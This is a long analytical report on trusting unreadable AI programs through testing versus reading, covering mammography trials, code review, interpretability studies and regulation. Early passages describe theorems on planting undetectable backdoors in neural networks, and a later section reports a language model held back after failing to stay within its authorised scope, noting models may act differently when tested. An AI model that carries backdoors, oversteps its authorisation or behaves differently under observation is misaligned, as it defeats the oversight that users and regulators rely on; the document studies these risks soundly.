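According to the theorem, someone who can only run the program has a negligible chance of finding even one input on which it differs from the honest version. This holds for every efficient testing method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. If a random application had one chance in 2^128 of carrying a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion applications a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of finding one.

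The proof assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. A person who read the program might well notice the signature check, so this result seems to favour reading over testing. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove another theorem about a simpler kind of network, in which random numbers fix the hidden units and training adjusts only the final weights. If a dishonest trainer tampers with the random numbers, even a reader who has every weight and all the training data cannot efficiently tell the tampered network from an honest one, assuming that a certain problem in geometry is as hard as cryptographers think.

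Neither theorem shows that ordinary training produces backdoors. Someone has to plant them on purpose. Because valid signatures almost never occur by chance, such a backdoor would add almost nothing to the failure rate in everyday use, and the rule of three would remain correct for ordinary applicants. The backdoor would do harm only when someone with the key used it. A bank should therefore care who trained its program and whether the bank can repeat the training itself. The hidden aims that Hubinger and colleagues describe would not require a dishonest trainer, but the theorems don't show how often training creates them.

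### A Swedish trial with 105,915 women

Mammography provides the best case for trusting tests. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to this procedure or to one supported by a program called Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies Transpara as a convolutional neural network, the usual type for images. No one can read it in the way Flint or Rudin would want.

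Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. HealthDay (2026) reports that the researchers randomised 105,934 women and left 19 out of the analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, published in January. The table combines these results with an earlier analysis of the same women. It uses figures that Sánchez collected and group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

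| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. Finding more cancers at screening does not by itself show a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused trouble. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted the cancers that surfaced before the next screening, either because the radiologists had missed them or because they had grown quickly. There were about 82 with AI and 93 without. A difference that small could be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer such cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. The result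 was still enough to support the conclusion the trial had set out to test, that AI-supported reading is not appreciably worse on this measure.

Reading the program could not have produced these numbers, because they depend as much on how Swedish radiologists react to its marks as on the program itself. The trial could measure them because the failures are common. Radiologists working in pairs had missed about a quarter of the cancers, so 100,000 women were plenty, whereas 100,000 flights would reveal almost nothing about a fault that appears once in a billion hours.

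The MASAI trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received treatment they didn't need. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by a panel of experts, says it is somewhat reassuring that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. A radiologist also looked at every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for letting the program read mammograms alone.

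Sánchez describes a study of 900 people with diabetes in which a neural network looked for eye damage without a specialist checking its answers. The network found 87 per cent of the cases and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the people without the condition.

Programs also change faster than trials can test them. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older version. Version 2.1 looks like an improvement, but MASAI did not test it. Doctors' performance may change as well. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study in which doctors who had got used to AI during colonoscopies found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4 per cent. The decline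 could have other causes, but a trial that ends after one round of screening would not detect such a change.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays on the shelf

Test results can also give a company reason to hold a program back. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to launch in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI could decide against releasing the model without understanding why it overstepped.

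A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model oversteps in one task out of 100, then 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance of showing it, and one clear instance proves that the fault exists. If it oversteps in one task out of 100,000, the same 300 tests will almost certainly not show it, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles ten million tasks daily. Language models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

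OpenAI's decision therefore supports using test results as a reason not to deploy a model. If a retrained version later passes the same tests, that will be weaker evidence, for the same reason as with inspection tools. The company will need new tests to learn whether the model's behaviour has improved in situations the original tests didn't cover.

### Where a test record is enough

| Use of an unreadable program | Can testing justify it? |
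|---|---|
| Sorting mammograms for radiologists | Yes, for the version and type of clinic in the trial |
| Sepsis alerts | Yes, at hospitals that have checked them on their own patients |
| Choosing which pneumonia patients to send home | Not with past records; a cautious trial might |
| Controlling an aircraft with no backup | No, because the tests would take too long |
| Running errands on a computer with narrow permissions | Often, if people can undo the mistakes |
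| Acting with wide permissions where one mistake could be catastrophic | No, though tests can show that it is unsafe |

Testing is good enough where people can notice errors and recover from them, because the first failures in use then serve as further tests. A radiologist who disagrees with Transpara can overrule it, and a clinic that sees more missed cancers can switch it off. The aircraft and the agent with wide permissions don't allow such recovery. Engineers can sometimes make testing sufficient by relying on the program for less, for example by letting a simple controller that has been proven correct override it. Tests then need to cover only the program's ordinary failures.

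The historical cases support reading programs less than their fame suggests. Testing at other hospitals exposed the faults in the X-ray network and the first sepsis program. Reading did reveal the asthma pattern, but the pneumonia network never reached a trial, so no one knows whether doctors would have caught its mistakes in one. Flint's side would have better evidence if a program passed a good trial and then harmed people through a fault that someone had predicted from reading it or a similar program. A few such cases would show that trials miss faults that readers can see.

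The strongest support for London's position would be a long record of unreadable programs performing as well in use as they did in trials. Health authorities could follow every such program that enters use after a randomised trial, and record whether its error rate stays near the trial's figure at new hospitals and after several years. The rule of three applies to this record too. If none of the first 30 programs went badly wrong, the true share that do could still be as high as 10 per cent, and it would take about 300 programs without a serious failure to bring that limit down to 1 per cent.

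## Whether people find the faults in programs they can read

In the hospital example, where each program had a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault, the readable program was the better choice only if readers caught more than two-thirds of such faults. To catch a fault, someone has to read the program and notice what is wrong. If 80 per cent of programs get a careful reader, and readers notice 80 per cent of the faults in the programs they read, they catch only 64 per cent of all faults (0.8 × 0.8), and the hospital would do better with the unreadable program. Experiments with readable models give some idea of how often people notice faults, and software companies, where AI systems now write much of the code, provide evidence about how often people read it.

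### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes four randomised experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts, and both versions of the model gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to how they presented the model.

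The two-fact version started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 apartments and learned their real prices. For each of 12 more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people with the hidden eight-fact model did in theirs. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though copying its predictions would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

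The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula ignored bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms and produced an unreasonably high price. Participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than participants who couldn't. The researchers then varied the experiment:

| Experiment | People | Main change | Did people who saw the formula correct the mistake less? |
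|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high, to match typical American ones | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $800,000 has moved halfway. People moved about as far with the visible two-fact formula as with the hidden eight-fact model, and about as far when the researchers told them the predictions came from a human expert.

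Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the missed mistakes. The first is that people who knew the formula could guess the high price it would give, and that guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate, which may have raised the estimate. The second is that the weights may have distracted them from the odd mix of rooms. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and without a warning, people who saw the formula still did worse, so the first explanation can't fully account for the missed mistakes. The warning helped, which fits the second explanation. But people who got the warning also learned which facts to look at, and that could have helped them whatever the cause.

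These were members of the public who earned between $1 and $2.50, and nobody had asked them to check the formula for faults. The researchers did look for faults. They saw the large weight on bathrooms, worked out which apartments it would misprice, and built their test around those apartments. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Being able to read the formula therefore helped people who studied it in advance for weaknesses, but not people who used it on one case after another. Rudin's electrical grid team was in the same position as the researchers, while a judge with a three-rule list would be in the same position as the participants, unless someone had studied the list for her.

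### Factory workers, doctors and planted mistakes

Later experiments also found little benefit from showing people a model's workings. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecast the demand for bicycles. Their average error was 108.75 with a visible model and 115.90 with a hidden one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) found that people adjusted a model's forecasts less when they could see how it worked. This helps when the model is right, but correcting a mistake requires an adjustment. Participants given no explanation of the model rated their own understanding highest, so people's reports that they understand a program are weak evidence that they do.

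After-the-fact explanations can have a similar effect. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study by Bansal and colleagues of more than 1,500 people. Participants were more likely to accept a recommendation, even a wrong one, when it came with an explanation.

Experts did better in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), which also included the X-ray experiment described earlier. Factory workers at Siemens inspected products with help from an AI system. Those who saw explanations along with its predictions performed 7.7 percentage points better than those who saw only the predictions, and found 13 per cent more defects. Nearly three-quarters of the workers who saw explanations outperformed the AI system on its own. A worker who knows what a scratch looks like can check a highlighted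 area against the product, whereas most people pricing apartments had no comparable knowledge of why a third bathroom adds little to a small flat.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a similar result from an experiment that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations helped them accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. The review also reports that clinicians sometimes relied on AI too much, particularly when short of time or when they found an explanation very reassuring.

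All these expert studies tested explanations of individual predictions. For readable models that experts can inspect as a whole, the main evidence is still the pneumonia model, in which reading exposed the faulty asthma pattern. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that lets doctors redraw a curve in such a model when they think it is wrong. Physicians have begun using it on models of pneumonia and sepsis risk. The formal evaluation, with seven data scientists, covered how easy the tool was to use and whether it suited their work. It did not measure how many known faults people found or whether the edits would have made patients better off, and a doctor could also mistakenly redraw a curve that was right.

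### Bun in eleven days

A program written in an ordinary programming language is readable in principle, however long it is. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the rewriting of a program too long for him to read in the time available. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner wrote the first version by hand in the language Zig, and by 2026 the Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments.

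Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because they had released a block twice or not at all. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026, Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate Bun into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and he merged the result after 11 days. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model that the company had not yet released, so this is an insider's account of the company's own product.

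Most of the checking was automatic. Bun's tests are written in a language that doesn't depend on Zig or Rust, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one operating system, they made almost 1.4 million checks, and Sumner says his team skipped or deleted none of them. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found a fault in code that had passed the compiler and looked plausible. The code handed a block of memory to another component to close later, but released the block immediately. The component would then have used memory that was no longer valid and released it a second time.

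Sumner read the translation guide, watched the output of the copies, checked that the reviewers were catching differences, and compared much of the old and new code side by side. He does not claim to have read all of it. The change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take over 5,000 hours to read at the earlier rate of 200 lines an hour. Someone reading nonstop for 11 days could have read about 5 per cent of them. Sumner could read faster where the new code closely followed code he already knew, but to finish in that time he would have had to read about 20 times faster, which is too fast to read carefully.

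### Nineteen regressions

By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the old program checked a condition, and the check also added a file to a list. In Zig, the check always ran. Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users receive, so the file never reached the list and part of Bun's development server broke. The engineers' test version kept the check, so it worked. A person comparing the two lines could easily have approved the new one.

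Another fault was easier for a reader to catch. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the translation set the size of each additional block of the list to 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the limit from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A comment directly above the number marked it as a stand-in until a later phase of the work, so anyone who read those lines carefully would have had good reason to ask whether that phase had happened. The tests didn't expose the mistake, and neither the AI reviewers nor Sumner stopped it.

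The new version also fixed 128 faults from the last Zig version, including memory leaks and crashes. Anthropic has used it since June in Claude Code, its programming tool, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the unreleased version number in his own copy of Claude Code. Since the merge, the team has completed 11 rounds of AI security review. It has also run 100 billion automatically generated inputs through the parts of Bun that interpret files. This led to about 15 more fixes, which people review.

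Bun is a favourable case for releasing code that nobody has read in full, because the old program served as a detailed specification, the tests already existed, and the team could recognise its own design in the translation. The count of 19 faults includes only those noticed within two months.

### Twice as many changes at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied new work instead of a translation. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before the company merges it into its code. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

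Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The researchers attribute only part of this rise to AI, a 1.46-fold increase in their main estimate, because other things also changed at the company.

The total number of pull requests rose even more, by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of 1.5. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. For every 1,000 pull requests before the change, the approximate numbers are:

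| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved it without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No person reviewed it | 110 | 990 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold. Before AI, the person who wrote an unreviewed change had at least read it, but when AI writes the change, possibly no person reads it.

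*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that open-source projects did not explicitly review most of the pull requests that people made with AI before closing them. Reviewers approved such work from outsiders faster than work from a project's core members. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged AI agents' work faster than people's on average, although reviewers commented more on the work of four of the five agents. Comments show that someone looked at a change, but not how well they understood it.

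### What flat revert rates can show

The company in the study merged 91 per cent of pull requests before the change and 85 per cent after it, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it broke something. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If lighter review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, reverts and bug fixes should have become more common.

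Revert rates are weaker evidence about comprehension, because an engineer can revert a change without understanding it. She only needs an alarm to know that something broke and the history to see what changed last. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reverts, and neither does code that works today but that nobody will be able to extend next year. Engineers may also ask an AI system to patch a broken change instead of undoing it. Bug-fix pull requests grew faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out slower damage.

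### Was understanding ever the safeguard?

One reading of this evidence is that software has always depended mostly on tests, monitoring and quick repairs, and that understanding mattered less than engineers thought. The old version of Bun leaked memory for years even though its maintainers knew it well. Tests and AI reviewers then checked a change much larger than any team could have read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people already approved half of all pull requests without comment in early 2025. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI help than code written without it.

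On the other reading, companies are using up understanding that they built over many years. Engineers who wrote the older code by hand can still tell when an AI system has misread it, but some will leave, and their successors may never have known that code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they were not significantly faster. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

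Under both readings, revert rates would stay flat for the first year or two, so these studies cannot show which is right. The first is well supported for programs with thorough tests and mistakes that people can undo. The second could be true even if nothing has gone wrong yet, so it is hard to refute, and for the same reason nobody has shown it to be true.

### Reading before a failure and after one

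Readable code has some value even if nobody has read it. When projects ran into Bun's limit on file names, engineers could trace the failure to one number and change it. If a neural network had made the same kind of mistake, engineers would have had no such number to find, and would have had to retrain the network and test it again for new faults.

This benefit comes only after a failure, and only if people notice the failure, they can undo the harm, and someone can still read the code well enough to repair it. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is worrying mainly because it bears on the last condition. An AI system might do the repair instead, but people would then rely on an unreadable program to understand the readable one.

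People need to read a program before its release if its first failure could kill someone or let an attacker in. A million lines of unread code give the person deciding whether to release them little more assurance than a neural network with the same test results. She can read a short program, such as AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, in full. For a long one, she can read a random sample, but the rule of three limits what that shows. If she read 300 of the 6,778 changes that went into the new Bun and found no serious fault, as many as 1 per cent of the changes, or about 68, could still contain one. This estimate assumes she would recognise every serious fault in the changes she read.

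Bodkin and colleagues also propose spot-checking people's understanding. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of AI research, and those responsible would have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would pause its development and any release that depended on it until they could. They would not need to explain the inner workings of a trained network, since nobody can. The prospect of an audit might make people read more carefully, but an engineer can explain a design well and still miss a stand-in number.

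### A trial with planted faults

A software company could test whether reading protects people by dividing its code into many separate parts and randomly assigning each to one of two rules. Under the first, a person would have to read every AI-written change and explain it without AI help before the company merged it. Under the second, the company would merge any change that passed automated tests and AI review. The tests and AI systems would be the same under both rules.

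The organisers would plant faults in the code and remove any that people had not found before releasing it to users. Some faults would resemble Bun's file-name limit, which a careful reader could spot, and others would resemble its vanishing check, which looks correct in both languages. This would measure how often people notice faults in code they read. For at least two years, the organisers would also count serious incidents that nobody had planted and record how long engineers took to find the cause of each, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without.

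If one change in 1,000 causes a serious incident and careful reading would halve that rate, the trial would need about 47,000 changes under each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need somewhat more if faults cluster in particular parts of the code. At its average pace, the company that He and colleagues studied handled about 94,000 changes, enough for both rules, in 13 or 14 months.

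If both groups had similar numbers of incidents and repaired them equally fast, reading in advance would have added little to good tests. If the unread code failed more often, companies would be giving up a safeguard by not reading it. If it failed equally often but took much longer to repair, especially after the engineers who remembered the older code had left, its readability would be less useful in an emergency than its owners had assumed.

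## What regulators require before an unreadable program is used

Rudin's first rule would bar a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. None of the European and American rules described here goes that far, although a narrower or local law may. Regulators instead ask for reasons that the affected person can understand, evidence that the program performs well, or a person to oversee it, or they limit where it can be used.

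| Rules | Main demand | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | reasons for the individual, with human review | in force |
| EU AI Act, on high-risk systems | human oversight and reasons for the individual | main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| US credit law | reasons for the individual | in force, but guidance on complex algorithms withdrawn |
| US bank guidance on models | evidence of performance | revised in April 2026, not enforceable |
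| US medical device law | evidence of performance | in force |
| European aviation guidance on learned programs | evidence of performance and restriction of the model | guidance, with detailed rules proposed |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a program alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

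The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

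An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought a company should give a woman it had scored the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) required an explanation that she could understand. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can tell which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must provide an explanation even if the calculation is complex.

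Under Austrian law, people generally could not get information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that EU law does not allow such a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The CJEU's words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation from a second model that reaches the same score in a different way. But the CJEU also said that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. A company can produce that statement by running the program again with different data, even if nobody can read the program. The ruling therefore limits which explanations companies may give but does not ban unreadable programs.

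Often one company calculates a score and another refuses the customer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that the scoring itself counts as an automated decision if the second company "draws strongly" on the score.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessments of people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their makers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. The article provides no way to measure whether a system is transparent enough, and its requirement that users can interpret the output is less strict than requiring that they can follow the computation behind it.

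Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand a system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The apartment-pricing experiments suggest that this is difficult even for people who can see a model's formula.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The right can apply even when a person made the final decision with the system's help, which Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover.

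In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, including Articles 13 (transparency) and 14 (human oversight). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter but covers only systems that count as high-risk, so someone refused a loan in late 2026 has a firmer claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

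### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to a lender's reasons for refusing them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" (quoted in The WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*). A lender cannot merely say that the applicant's score was too low.

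The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, twice explained how this duty applies to complex programs. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the CFPB's position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) was that lenders using complex algorithms for credit decisions owed applicants specific reasons even if they could not identify those reasons from the model. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) added that lenders could not simply tick reasons on the CFPB's sample form if those were not the real ones.

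This position limited the use of unreadable models. A lender that could not find the true reasons for its model's refusals could not lawfully use the model to refuse anyone, whether or not a readable model was equally accurate.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal either of them. However, applicants can no longer cite current Bureau guidance that a model's complexity is no excuse.

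Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires anyone, including employers, landlords and insurers, to notify people they turn down because of information in a credit report (Federal Register, 2024).

### One refused loan in Vienna and Chicago

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of €10,000 from a bank in Vienna or $10,000 from a bank in Chicago. Both banks use the same neural network to make the decision and refuse anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10 per cent. Nobody at either bank can read the network, but the banks can run it again on altered versions of her application.

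| Application | Estimated chance of default | Result |
|---|---|---|
| as submitted, with debts of 12,000 and two late payments | 14% | refused |
| debts of 9,000 | 11% | refused |
| debts of 6,000 | 8% | approved |
| no late payments | 9% | approved |
| income higher by 5,000 | 12% | refused |

If a bank in Vienna uses an unreadable program to refuse a woman a loan and she asks why, the bank must explain which of her data it used and how it reached the refusal. It could write that it estimates the risk of default from income, debts and payment record, and that she would have got the loan with debts of €6,000 or with no late payments. An Austrian court might accept this explanation. She can also ask to see her data and might discover that one of the late payments was someone else's. She can then contest the refusal and ask for a person at the bank to intervene.

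The Chicago bank must give her its principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It could write "debts too high for income" and "late payments". It does not have to say how much less debt would have been enough. These US rules also give her no comparable right to have a person reconsider the decision. If the bank used a credit report, it must also name the company that supplied it, so she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes.

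The Chicago bank also has to decide which reasons are the principal ones. With a point score, the official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare the applicant's points for each item with other applicants' average and report the items on which she fell furthest short. A network doesn't give separate points. In the table, cutting her debts to 6,000 lowers the estimate by six percentage points and removing the late payments lowers it by five, so debt seems to matter more. If the bank had tried debts of 9,000 instead, the estimate would have fallen by only three percentage points and late payments would have come first. Both comparisons are accurate, so a legal duty to be accurate doesn't settle how the bank should rank its reasons.

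Such letters may help her correct a mistake or improve her chances next time. They are much less useful for finding a fault in the network as a whole, because each letter concerns one applicant and people the network wrongly approves don't get one. The suspected asthma fault in the pneumonia network would have caused a similar error by making risky cases look safe.

### What bank supervisors look for

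Banks lose money on wrongly approved loans, so supervisors have a reason to care about them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It recommends comparing a model's estimates with what later happened, having independent experts challenge the model, and monitoring it for as long as the bank uses it.

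The guidance says that a bank may be unable to justify some models by theory, and suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank that compared its network with a point score would produce the figures that Rudin's second rule requires. But the guidance does not say that the other model should be readable or that the bank should publish the result.

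Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance treats complexity as a source of risk and recommends closer scrutiny of models that matter more to the bank, so an important credit network should receive a thorough review.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would have to rely on its own policies for managing the risk, even though the model would be much harder to read than an ordinary credit network. The bank would still have to give applicants specific reasons for rejecting them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining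 credit-scoring models.

### Medical programs and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including many diagnostic programs, and it does not require the programs to be readable. Most programs that use AI reach the market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Tests on stored patient records are often enough to show this. A new kind of device may need a clinical study. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised a neural network that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes, based on a study of 900 patients.

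In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on devices that contain AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the draft recommends testing a program on data kept separate from its training data, measuring its performance in different groups of patients, and checking for hostile inputs and declining accuracy. Zech and colleagues found with their X-ray network that separate data are not enough if they come from the same hospitals as the training data. The draft also recommends confirming performance under real-world conditions, which could expose that kind of fault if the tests included other hospitals.

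This is close to London's view, though he would also ask for trials that follow patients.

US law favours readable programs in one respect. Some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A point score can meet this condition more easily than a neural network, so its maker has a better chance of avoiding FDA review. The exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical images, and it does not require the readable program to be as accurate as a network.

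### Learned components in aircraft

European aviation guidance restricts learned programs according to the harm a failure could cause. Aviation authorities normally judge software partly by how its engineers turned written requirements into code, but nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed "learning assurance" in guidance from March 2024. A developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component works well enough on new data and in all foreseeable conditions.

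EASA also says that any safety-related AI system should be explainable, meaning that people can get understandable and reliable information about how the program produces its results, in as much detail as they need. Pilots and accident investigators would need different explanations. EASA accepts that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box", and that other measures may have to deal with the remaining risk.

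The 2024 guidance initially excludes learned components from the two most critical levels of aircraft software. The table shows how often regulators generally tolerate failures of each severity in large aircraft, and how many failure-free hours the rule of three would require to demonstrate that rate.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Failure-free test hours | Component trained on labelled examples |
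|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | excluded at first |
| B | hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | excluded at first |
| C | major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | allowed |
| D | minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | allowed |

EASA's reasons for the exclusion include limited experience and a lack of methods for meeting the hardest requirements at these levels. The limits of testing support the same boundary, since a hundred copies running at once could complete the test hours for level C in about four months but would need 34 years for level B. The guidance initially allows only level D for components trained without labelled examples.

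A draft standard for learned components from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two industry standards bodies, also covers nothing above level C. Collision advice like that from ACAS X would probably fall above that limit.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says that the proposal would initially limit how critical AI systems may be and would bar them from learning in service. Developers would have to retrain a program separately and introduce the new version through a controlled process. This would prevent a program from changing unnoticed after its tests, but the developer would still have to show that each new version was safe.

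The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view in the same article. It considers black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA's approach would let an airline use a program that did not meet this standard if the possible harm was limited and the other evidence was good enough.

EASA has since begun to consider more independent systems. In June 2026 it published draft guidance, open for comment until 12 August, that covers programs trained by trial and error and operations in which no person may be present (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It advised authorities to ask whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong and whether the tests covered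 abnormal conditions. The paper gives no example of a learned component that EASA has approved.
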